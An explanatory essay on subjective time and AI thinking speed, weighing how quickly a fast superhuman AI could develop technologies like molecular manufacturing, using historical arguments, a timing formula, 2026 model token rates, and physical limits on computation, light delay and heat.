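# Subjective time and how soon a superhuman AI could reach hard physical technologies

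## The argument and its parts

In writing about artificial intelligence, subjective time measures how much thinking a mind has done. One subjective year is as much thinking as a human does in a calendar year. A mind that runs as software could go through more or less than one subjective year per calendar year, since a computer need not think at the pace of a brain. The number of subjective years per calendar year is the mind's speedup, or s. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that, given a large speedup, inventions that would take humans centuries or millennia, such as molecular manufacturing or a cure for ageing, would follow a superhuman AI within years, perhaps within days. Their critics answer that much of the time it takes to invent something is not spent thinking.

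The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that copies the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as the original did. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

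The arithmetic is correct. A calendar year has about 8,766 hours, and at a million-fold speedup a thousand subjective years take a thousandth of that, or just under nine hours. Bostrom's example of a thesis written in an afternoon is also reasonable, since four hours at a ten-thousand-fold speedup give about four and a half years of thought without sleep. His other example is less accurate. In it, a mind running at the same speed watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, but a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would be about an hour and a quarter for that mind.

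The slip is harmless, and the teacup is the more useful of the two examples because it falls at the same speed however fast the observer thinks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind, which might partly cope by being very small or living in a virtual world. But a virtual world would not help much with building a real factory.

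### Dividing by the speedup

The simple argument has one step, which is to divide the number of years humans would need to reach some technology by the speedup, s. If humans would need 1,000 years and s is a million, the answer is about nine hours. If they would need 300 years and s is only 100, it is three years.

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong argued that fast AIs "accelerate history". However history would have gone, one can take the expected wait for a human achievement and divide it by the AIs' speed. The comment answered an objection drawn from chess, where a program's playing strength grows only with the logarithm of its thinking time. If research is like that, an AI that thinks a thousand times longer may not get nearly a thousand times further. The commenter replied that progress can be measured in years, however sharply returns diminish. Perhaps the theory of 2110 would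 be hardly better than the theory of 2100, but someone who had either of them in 2031 would still be far ahead of everybody else.

That reply is sound but incomplete. Human researchers also meet diminishing returns, so a forecast of how long they would take already includes them. But "a thousand years of human progress" also means a thousand years in which a whole civilisation of researchers thinks in parallel, runs experiments, waits for the results, builds instruments and argues over funding. One emulation that thinks for a thousand subjective years does only one person's thinking for that time. We can divide the civilisation's thousand years by s only if there are enough fast minds to replace the researchers, and if the laboratories and workshops speed up along with them.

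How much this matters depends on the goal. It may matter very little for a mathematical theorem, which requires no cell cultures or concrete, so the division could be nearly right there. The dispute is over hard physical technologies, meaning those that known physics appears to allow but that humanity has no worked-out way to build. Bostrom listed several in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, including cures for ageing, space colonisation, self-replicating nanobots and the uploading of minds into computers. The class also includes atomically precise manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology, which means building objects by placing atoms or molecules where a design specifies. Star-scale engineering is another example, such as a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of collectors that would capture most of the sun's light. The class excludes a very long bridge,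 because engineers know how to go about building one, and faster-than-light travel, because known physics appears to forbid it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that machine researchers would fit many years of progress into far less time predates talk of million-fold speeds. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, reached it by considering the number of researchers. He imagined an artificial scientific community with 100 times the capacity of the human one, and asked readers to suppose that the previous hundred years' advances, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers, had all arrived in a single year.

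He also had a small model of how the community would get so large. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation describes how money adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size. Because each quantity increases the other, c reaches infinity in a finite time, about 11 years for R = 0.1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years.

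K. Eric Drexler added thinking speed to the argument a year later in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular nanotechnology widely known. He expected machine engineers to think around a million times faster than human ones and to design molecular machinery, among other things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave the idea its most quoted form in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces the opening. Yudkowsky observed that computing speeds double every two years and asked what happens once computers do the research. If a doubling takes two subjective years of work, the first takes two calendar years, but researchers who are then twice as fast finish the next in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the following one three. The series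 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

In *Singularity* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson called Yudkowsky's argument the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth he had seen, but challenged its main assumption. He read Yudkowsky as tying the pace of hardware progress to the amount of computation behind it, counting either all of humanity's computation or only that of hardware research. The first reading fits history poorly, because humanity grew for a very long time while computing hardware did not improve at all. As for the second, Hanson believed that the pace of doubling had not risen in proportion to the number of people in hardware research over the previous half-century, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also did not expect that doubling their number the following year would double the pace.

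In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the endless doublings illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation, but he kept the conclusion. He was still correcting readers who did sums with the curve in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where he called it "a metaphor, not a projection". In 1998 he defended the conclusion by asking sceptics whether they agreed that the world would have changed beyond recognition in a million years, or a billion. Anyone who says yes accepts that the change is possible and objects only to its speed, which faster minds alter.

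The argument works well against someone who thinks a technology is far off, but only if they accept that humans would eventually develop it. It also leaves open whether anything besides thought would speed up. On that point, Yudkowsky relied on Drexler, who he said had assured him that fast infrastructures could exist.

### Faster minds and more numerous minds

He returned to the model ten years later, in Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), and there the distinction between the two kinds of time does the mathematical work. Write y for the subjective time that researchers have spent and R(y) for the speed of the computers they have built by then. As long as the researchers are people, y goes up by one year per year. Suppose instead that they are emulations running on their own chips. Then the rate at which they live through subjective time *is* the speed of the chips:

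dy/dt = R(y).

If R grows exponentially, R(y) = e^y, the solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity at the calendar date C. If R stays flat for a while because the researchers are stuck, they are stuck for as many subjective years as anyone else would be, but at a thousand-fold speedup, ten subjective years pass in less than four calendar days.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to distinguish the effect of speeding up researchers from the effect of giving them faster tools. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had sealed computers from ten years in the future, the time per doubling might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. If the engineers were instead emulations running on chips from six doublings ahead, their rate of progress in calendar time would rise by a factor of 64. One commenter objected to the first scenario, saying that engineers could not simulate modern chips on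 old machines, and Yudkowsky conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

The same essay distinguishes faster minds from more numerous ones. Yudkowsky wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Solomonoff had inferred the opposite, using the same factor of 100. He added that the parts of a single large machine would share ideas far better than people do, so n times the capacity might give much more than n times the science. Neither had data. An argument based only on speed does not depend on who is right, because a mind that runs a hundred times faster has the same thoughts in the same order, only sooner. It can therefore work through a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last, which a larger group of minds may not be able to do any faster.

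Yudkowsky called the emulated engineers "not the tiniest bit realistic", largely because someone would also make them smarter and more numerous. His more important assumption for physical technology was that the researchers had fast sensors and manipulators that improved along with the chips. He noted that if hands and eyes turned out to be the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of progress instead of the computers'. The model shows a whole economy speeding up because he assumed that these physical tools would speed up along with the computers.

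Bostrom's version has no infinities. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* he said that machines would invent on "digital timescales". He called the effect "a telescoping of the future", in which technologies that humans might eventually have developed would arrive, possibly quite rapidly. The entrepreneur Vikas Shah quotes a stronger wording from him, in which developments that once seemed millennia away arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence. The words "soon" and "possibly" allow for a wide range of timescales.

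Other writers' estimates differ widely. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her forecast and disagrees with it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, expects results to come slowly however fast the thinking is, because experiments on living things "take calendar time", as he writes on his blog The Technium. Both Cotra and Kelly accept that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but they disagree about which parts of it would go faster.

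### A formula for the wait

One line of algebra can hold the pieces apart. It is a simplification introduced here for bookkeeping, and none of the writers above uses it:

T = W/s + Nτ + B

T is the calendar time from the arrival of the fast mind to the finished technology. W is the serial work needed to reach the goal, measured in human-equivalent years of thinking that must happen one step after another. N is the number of experimental rounds. Each round is one cycle of test and result that must finish before anyone can plan the next, and τ (tau) is the calendar time each round takes. B is construction time, the calendar time needed to make the tools, the factories and the final product once the design is known.

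At s = 1 the formula gives the human case, W + Nτ + B. The simple argument divides this entire sum by s. But s measures thinking speed, so it should divide only W, the one term that consists of thinking.

Suppose a technology needs 10,000 years of serial thinking. At a speedup of s = 100, the thinking takes 100 calendar years. At s = 1,000,000, it takes less than four days. If the technology also needs 20 rounds of experiments lasting six months each and five years of construction (numbers invented for this example), that adds 15 calendar years.

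| Speedup | Thinking alone (W/s) | Total (T) | Answer by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 10,015 years | 10,015 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 115 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 16 years | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | under 4 days | 15 years | under 4 days |

At a speedup of 100, the simple argument is roughly right because thinking still takes most of the time. At a speedup of a million, it is off by a factor of about 1,500. Thinking time, W/s, equals the rest of the time, Nτ + B, at a speedup of about 670. Beyond that point, further speedup could at most halve the total. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a job speeds up, the other parts soon account for nearly all the time.

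If s is large, the example also weakens a common objection to fast timelines, that some goal may be thousands of years of work away. With s at a million, thousands of years of *thinking* would take days, and W would have to exceed 15 million years in this example before thinking took longer than everything else. If s is 100, the objection is strong.

The formula assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. Real projects overlap stages where they can, for example by designing the factory while the last tests run, and this shortens T. But a project still takes at least as long as its longest stage, and the sum of three stages is at most three times the longest. Ignoring overlap therefore overstates T by at most a factor of three, which is small compared with the factors of a thousand that separate the two camps.

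Treating s as constant is a cruder simplification. If the mind gets faster as it works, as in Yudkowsky's model, the first term becomes the integral of dy/s(y) from 0 to W, and the thinking finishes sooner than it would at the starting speed. The variables also depend on one another. A mind with subjective centuries to think might replace some experiments with reasoning, which would raise W and lower N, or design instruments that shorten τ. A mind that thinks better than a human, as well as faster, might need less serial work. *Superintelligence 5* lists this "quality" superintelligence as a separate form from speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together.

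### What has to be true

The argument that a fast mind could build a Dyson swarm within a few years depends on several largely unrelated premises all being true.

The speedup must be large for the whole mind, not only for its components. Writers do not always distinguish the two. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom used the million-fold figure for a single artificial neuron, and five years later he applied it to a complete emulation. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a lower figure of at least 10,000 on existing computer hardware. In the example above, the difference between 10,000 and a million changed the result by about one calendar year out of 16, but with a W of ten million years it would change the result by nearly a thousand years.

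For the argument to hold, a subjective year must also yield about as much progress as a year of human work. It may yield less if a lone mind becomes less original or slows down after using up the easy ideas, or if a large population of fast minds duplicates its own work.

The wait for experiments is short only if there are few rounds (N) or each round takes little time (τ), and these are separate questions. In many cases physics and biology limit how short τ can be, since thinking faster doesn't make a cell divide sooner. N depends on how much a very good thinker could work out from existing data, simulation and known theory, and this is where the two sides' views of what science is seem to differ most.

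Construction also has to be quick. The construction time, B, might be short for a single molecular device. For a structure around the sun, B depends mostly on doubling time, which is how long an industry or a population of machines takes to produce a second copy of itself. An AI that finishes its design in an afternoon still has to wait for the doublings.

Finally, the goal has to be reachable. The formula assumes that W and N are finite, but they would not be for a device that physics permits and no sequence of discoveries and tools leads to. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture would, if true, supply this premise. It is the hypothesis that a civilisation which never stops doing research will eventually obtain every important capability physics allows.

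## How fast a mind could run, from present chips to computronium

Comparing a brain with a computer part by part gives a speedup, s, higher than Bostrom's million. A busy neuron fires about 200 times a second and a processor runs through a few billion clock cycles a second, so the processor looks about ten million times faster.

The division is correct, but a firing and a clock cycle do very different amounts of work. A person can recognise a face in about 300 milliseconds, enough time for perhaps 60 firings in a row, while a language model can need tens of millions of clock cycles to produce one word.

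### Clock cycles and tokens

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, counts the processor cycles a language model uses to write. The model produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, it must pass data through perhaps 100 layers, finishing one before starting the next. Each layer needs at least two multiplications of large tables of numbers (matrices), also one after the other. The model cannot start on a token until it has produced the previous one.

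The example chip is Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading from the nearest memory on the chip takes around 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With the overhead of starting each job, even a tiny matrix multiplication lasts about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep most of the chip busy lasts at least 100 microseconds. The delay for a token is then

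200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which comes to 50 tokens a second, or 28 million clock ticks per token. During the same 20 milliseconds the chip can also work on tokens for many other users, so its total output can be far higher. None of those users gets an answer any sooner, though.

The post concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, which seems too strong. The conclusion rests partly on an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, enough to run a 2024 model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The brain may have that capacity, but nobody thinks a thousand words a second. The post also describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed, but someone who reads 240 words a minute reads only about five tokens a second.

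### The fastest models of 2026

Ordinary service has hardly sped up since then. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model at the time, could generate up to 750 tokens a second. It described this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

The faster service runs on different hardware. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a conventional AI chip keeps them in separate memory and must fetch them again for every token. Cerebras (2026), which makes the hardware for OpenAI's fast service, explains that adding more chips often doesn't help, because the chips must synchronise after every layer, and beyond some number of chips this takes more time than sharing the work saves. Cerebras instead uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes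 of memory spread among its 900,000 cores. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next.

Other systems are faster still, but they run smaller models. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on an NVIDIA system running Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights. The system's software plans every transfer between its 256 chips in advance, down to the clock cycle, because at such speeds setting up a transfer can take longer than the transfer itself.

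The highest of these rates comes from the start-up Taalas, which builds a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. Its founder, Bajic, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, at 17,000 tokens a second. Willison (2026), covering the launch in February in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, pointed out that the model dated from July 2024. To fit it on the chip, Taalas also stored the weights at very low precision, which Bajic concedes lowered the quality of the answers. The model is fast, but it is too weak to design a nanofactory.

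### From tokens to subjective years

To calculate a speedup, the table compares these rates with assumed human speeds of 240 words a minute for reading, 150 for speaking, and 60 for fast typing. It counts a token as three-quarters of a word.

| Model | Tokens per second | Speedup over reading | Over speaking | Over typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 50 | 9 | 15 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast service | 750 | 140 | 225 | 560 |
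| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 180 | 290 | 740 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 640 | 1,030 | 2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard-wired | 17,000 | 3,200 | 5,100 | 12,800 |

These speeds are for producing text. Models read much faster, because they can process all the words of a document in parallel. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's models can read several books in seconds. In reading, they already match what Bostrom imagined for an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, but they would take longer than the afternoon he gave it to write a thesis. GPT-5.6 Sol could output 80,000 words in under two and a half minutes, but the four and a half years of thought behind them would take about a week at a speedup of 225.

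The speaking column is the closest of the three to a measure of reasoning, if one word of a model's written reasoning does about as much as one word of a person's inner speech. Nobody knows whether it does. People also think in images and hunches that never become words, and models sometimes write pages about things a person would see at a glance. Let r be the number of tokens a model produces per second, and k the number it needs for the thinking a person does in an hour. Then

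s = 3,600 r / k.

An hour of speech is 9,000 words, or k = 12,000 tokens. At 750 tokens a second, this gives the table's s = 225. If the same thinking takes the model 100,000 tokens, s falls to 27, and if it takes only 3,000, s rises to 900.

The first AI able to do some new kind of work may well have a high k. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gave the example of chess. In 1997 Deep Blue was about as strong as Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary machines could play at the top human level only with far more thinking time than their human opponents had. Machines later became both better and faster at chess, but a superhuman AI might think slowly at first.

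Accounting for working hours, however, raises the estimate. A researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, while a model can run for all 8,766. If a subjective year means a year of research work, every figure in the table rises by a factor of more than four, and the 225 becomes almost 1,000.

Generating tokens is also only part of a task. Cerebras compared whole tasks on the fast and standard services and found that GPT-5.6 Sol finished professional assignments, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it was 6.9 times faster. If tokens came 14 times faster, then about 12% of the original time on the assignments, and 8% on the exam questions, went to steps that did not speed up, such as waiting for other software. Even infinitely fast tokens would then make the assignments only about nine times faster. Cerebras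 sells the service and made these measurements itself, but the shortfall is what Amdahl's law predicts.

A speedup of about 100 to 1,000 times seems a fair estimate for the best models of 2026 on work they can do. At 225 times, the 10,000 years of serial thinking in the earlier example would take 44 calendar years, three times as long as the experiments and construction. So at present speeds, the objection that a goal may be thousands of years of work away is still a serious one.

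### Faster minds compared with more minds

A data centre's chips could instead run more copies of a model. This adds parallel computation, which Genewein and colleagues call "breadth", but only more sequential computation, which they call "depth", raises s. A thousand copies at s = 100 do 100,000 subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, but no single train of thought gets further than 100 subjective years.

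For decades, it has been much easier to make computers do more things at once than to make them do each thing faster. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson on how fast processors improved at running a single sequence of instructions. In the 1980s the gain was 52% a year, which doubles the speed in about 20 months. By 2018 it had fallen to 3%, which doubles the speed in 23 years. Most progress since has come from parallelism.

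Yudkowsky has argued that because processors can carry out a billion steps in sequence each second and neurons only about a hundred, a skilled designer should be able to build general intelligence from fewer total operations. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this on engineering grounds. A chip with 100 billion transistors that performs one instruction at a time wastes nearly all of them, whereas the same circuit can do billions of simple operations per cycle in parallel. The reply also points out that the systems behind AI's progress so far are highly parallel. But this argument concerns efficiency, and someone in a hurry may accept the waste. The jump from about 54 to 750 tokens a second came from hardware that moves data less, and it made a single train of thought faster without any change to the model.

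### A million-fold speedup on silicon

To think a million times faster than a person speaks, a model would have to produce 3.3 million tokens a second, or one every 0.3 microseconds. If each token takes 200 multiplications in a row, each multiplication must finish in 1.5 nanoseconds, or two ticks of the A100's clock. A speedup of 10,000 would require 33,000 tokens a second, about twice what Taalas reached with its small model and 44 times what OpenAI offered with a large one.

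In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips outlined how hardware could reach a million-fold speedup over human thought. Present chips reuse the same multipliers for one part of the model after another. The engineer proposed giving every weight its own multiplier. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. The engineer assumed that a person's response to an event passes through 187 layers of neurons, and that the hardware needs ten clock cycles for each layer. On those assumptions, a million-fold speedup would require a clock speed of between 6 and 10 gigahertz. At the H100's clock speed of about 1.8 gigahertz, the proposed hardware would still give a speedup of roughly 180,000 to 280,000 times.

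Another commenter objected that signals need time to cross so much silicon. A machine with 10^15 multipliers, perhaps enough for a human-level mind, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes just over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole machine could synchronize at most about 300,000 times a second. That is only 300 times the brain's rate, if the brain works at a kilohertz. The engineer answered that the chips need not share a clock, and that data could move through them as on an assembly line. But an assembly line raises output without shortening the time each item takes, so it would help little if a mind must finish one thought before starting the next.

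The smaller machine avoids the objection more easily. It would cover about 310 square metres, which light crosses in around 60 nanoseconds. At a million-fold speedup, a response that takes a person 300 milliseconds would have to take 300 nanoseconds, so the layout would have to be very good. The engineer doubted that anyone would build it, since the same silicon makes far more money in slower systems shared among many users.

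### Computronium and the limits of physics

Some writers look beyond silicon to computronium. The word dates to 1991, when Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "programmable matter" for simulating real objects, made of many small computing elements that each exchange data only with their neighbours. It has since come to mean any hypothetical matter that computes as well as physics allows. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines it as the "theoretically best possible computer per unit of matter".

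How good that could be depends on several physical limits. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The principle limits speed only indirectly, because a computer that erases more bits each second must get rid of more heat.

Bremermann's limit is about the rate of processing. It combines Einstein's E = mc² with Planck's constant h to give mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of computer. The physicist Seth Lloyd later reached a similar figure by a more careful route. It starts from a theorem of Margolus and Lev Levitin, which Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, states as

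operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ,

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible state and ħ is h divided by 2π. To do anything, a bit has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it, and a quantum system with little energy can only change slowly. *Molecular Electronics* carries out the last step, which is to put in the whole energy of a one-kilogram computer, E = mc². The result is 4mc²/h, exactly four times Bremermann's figure, or about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

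Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes an "ultimate laptop", with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, that performs about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the laptop could do the arithmetic of about 5 × 10^35 brains. Lloyd's total counts everything the computer does at once, so it doesn't imply an equal speedup. The laptop holds about 10^31 bits, and each can flip about 10^19 times a second. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit could flip some three billion times. Nearly all the work therefore has to happen locally, without waiting for signals from the other side of the machine.

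If each step of a thought requires a signal to cross the whole laptop, the machine can take about three billion steps a second. That is about 15 million times a neuron's 200 firings a second, not far from the speedup given by naively comparing clock speeds with neuron firing rates. Most of the 35 orders of magnitude go into running more thoughts at once.

Shrinking the computer would make its computation more serial. Lloyd considers compressing the kilogram until it is on the verge of becoming a black hole, with a radius of about 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The number of operations per second stays the same, but there are now only about 4 × 10^16 bits, and a signal gets around the machine in the time it takes to flip one, so the computation is fully serial. A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in far less than a billionth of a second, which limits its practical use.

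Lloyd's ceiling may be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter bounds from gravity, about a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. A serial limit of around 10^41 operations a second would still allow a speedup of a million.

These calculations give physical limits rather than designs. The ultimate laptop turns all of its mass into energy for computing and runs at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a small piece of the Big Bang. The limits show that known physics does not forbid minds much faster than ours, but not whether anyone could build one or how long it would take.

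### Why a large mind is a slow one

Light crosses the Earth's diameter in about 42 milliseconds. For a mind at s = 1,000,000, that is nearly 12 subjective hours, so a message and its reply between opposite sides of a planet-sized brain would take about a subjective day. Turning a planet into computronium would therefore not produce a single, very fast planet-sized mind.

A human brain gives some idea of how much delay a mind can tolerate. Signals in the optic nerve travel at about 13 metres a second, and at that speed one would need ten milliseconds to cross a brain 13 centimetres wide. If a fast mind is to feel no greater subjective delay than this, light has to cross it within ten milliseconds divided by s. Its greatest width is then

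3,000 kilometres / s.

At a speedup of 100, the mind could spread over 30 kilometres. At 10,000 it would have to fit within 300 metres, about the size of a large data centre, and at a million within three metres. At a billion it could be at most three millimetres wide.

| Width of the mind | Light crosses it in | Subjective delay at s = 100 | At s = 10,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
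| 3 metres | 10 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1 second |
| The Earth | 42 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | nearly 12 hours |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 115 days | 32 years |

The ten-millisecond rule is rough. A mind might think quickly in a small core and occasionally consult a large, slow memory. Some kinds of thought may also need little long-distance communication. But a computer that filled the Earth's orbit would work more like a civilisation whose members write letters than like a single thinker.

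Hutter distinguishes two ways computing could grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers until it is computronium. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of the same quality. Inward growth can speed up an individual mind by shortening the distances between the computer's parts, while outward growth mainly adds minds.

### Power and heat

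Thinking faster need not take more energy per thought. If each step uses the same amount of energy at any speed, a thousand subjective years take a fixed amount of energy, and a higher s only means that the power supply must deliver it in less time.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, the same as the estimate for a brain, but draws 700 watts where a brain uses 20. At 700 watts, a thousand years of thought would take about 6.1 gigawatt-hours. Doing that thinking in nine hours would require 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large power station. That is within the range of what companies now build, and OpenAI (2026) plans to deploy its own chip, Jalapeño, at gigawatt scale. The same power could instead run a million minds at human speed, so the owner would need a strong reason to choose the single fast one.

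Removing the heat is harder, because the light delay requires the mind to be small. A sphere three metres across that used 700 megawatts would have to shed 25 megawatts from every square metre of its surface, compared with about 0.7 megawatts per square metre for an H100. Water could be piped through the interior, but if it could warm by only 50 degrees, more than three tonnes would have to flow through every second. Hardware as efficient as the brain would reduce the total power to 20 megawatts. Each square metre of the sphere's surface would then shed about as much heat as an H100's does now, and cooling the interior would take about 100 kilograms of water a second.

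The room for further efficiency gains is disputed. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. If a computer could reach that limit, it could run a mind a million times faster than a human brain on about 40 watts. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that the brain performs roughly 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the junctions between neurons, using ten watts. It argues that a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, too little for a reliable operation that erases information.

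A reversible computer avoids erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards, so Landauer's principle does not apply to it in the same way. But according to the reply, such designs are slower, larger and more sensitive to noise. If so, a fast mind may have to accept the heat that erasing produces, because the known way around Landauer's limit would slow it down.

### Building the faster computer

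Arguments that give an AI the speed of computronium and then ask how soon it could invent advanced technologies are circular, because computronium is one of those technologies. No one has worked out how to build it, and doing so would probably require control over individual atoms. An AI developing molecular manufacturing has to run on computers made without it, so for that project s is the speed of ordinary chips.

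The usual reply is that improvement can go in stages, so nobody has to assume the final speed at the start. An AI on present chips designs somewhat better ones, moves to those, and designs the next generation faster. Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings works this way, and so does Hutter's account, in which software minds design better computers and better machines to make them.

The reply is sound, but the early stages can take most of the time. As an invented example, suppose four generations of hardware, each ten times faster than the last, take s from 100 to a million. Each generation requires 1,000 subjective years of serial design work and one calendar year of manufacture and testing. The first design takes ten calendar years, the second takes one, the third about five weeks, and the fourth less than four days. With the four years of manufacture and testing, the whole sequence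 lasts about 15 years, two-thirds of which go to the first design. A mind that stayed at s = 100 until all four designs were ready would need 41 years, so upgrading in stages still helps a great deal.

After that, manufacturing limits the pace. Hutter expects factories in the outside world to still make the hardware, although he also expects their machines to improve at an accelerating pace. If each generation of hardware takes at least a year to make and test, ten generations take at least ten years, however little time the thinking takes. Yudkowsky's doublings avoid this limit only because he assumes that the factories speed up too.

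The first step of such a loop already exists. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design of Jalapeño, a chip that will run later models. The chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished plans go to the factory, in nine months. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months, counted from the first hiring of the team. Both figures are short for a chip of this kind. But OpenAI does not report how long the work would have taken without the models, and it also credits close work between its software and hardware engineers. *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more the year after. It was deep into work on a second version and had begun to plan a third.

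A cycle can be shorter when less changes. Bajic writes that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months. This adapts an existing kind of chip to a new model, and developing a new kind of chip takes more work.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* raises a more serious doubt about the stages. It argues that current chipmaking methods are close to the best they can be, and that the nanotechnology that would replace them is mostly a pipe dream. If so, progress could stall at a stage where the next faster computer needs tools that no earlier computer can help make in a reasonable time. The case against nanotechnology rests partly on the claim that living cells are already about as good as such machines can get, which many supporters of nanotechnology would dispute. Until that is settled, the staged argument supports a gradual rise in s from the present hundreds,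 but doesn't show that s would reach a million.

### The view from inside

The minds that live through such a rise might not notice it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, where all the extra computing power goes into speeding up the world and its inhabitants equally. Because everything speeds up together, they couldn't detect the change with any clock inside their world. If they could see outside, they would see the outside slow down. If computing power grew towards infinity at some finite date, they would have an endless subjective future before that date and would see the outside universe gradually come to a halt.

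Outsiders, by contrast, see the software society speed up until they can follow it only through slow-motion recordings, and eventually it runs too fast for their instruments to record. Hutter uses this difference to argue that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, no individual gets faster, but the society may invent more per calendar year.

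Computers would seem slow to a fast mind. At a speedup of s = 1,000,000, a three-gigahertz processor completes 3,000 cycles per subjective second, which is slower than the earliest electronic computers were for the people who used them. A simulation that keeps a present-day researcher waiting overnight would keep this mind waiting for more than a thousand subjective years, unless it had better hardware or found a shorter calculation. Waiting nine months for new chips would take about 170 subjective years at a speedup of 225, and 750,000 years at a speedup of a million.

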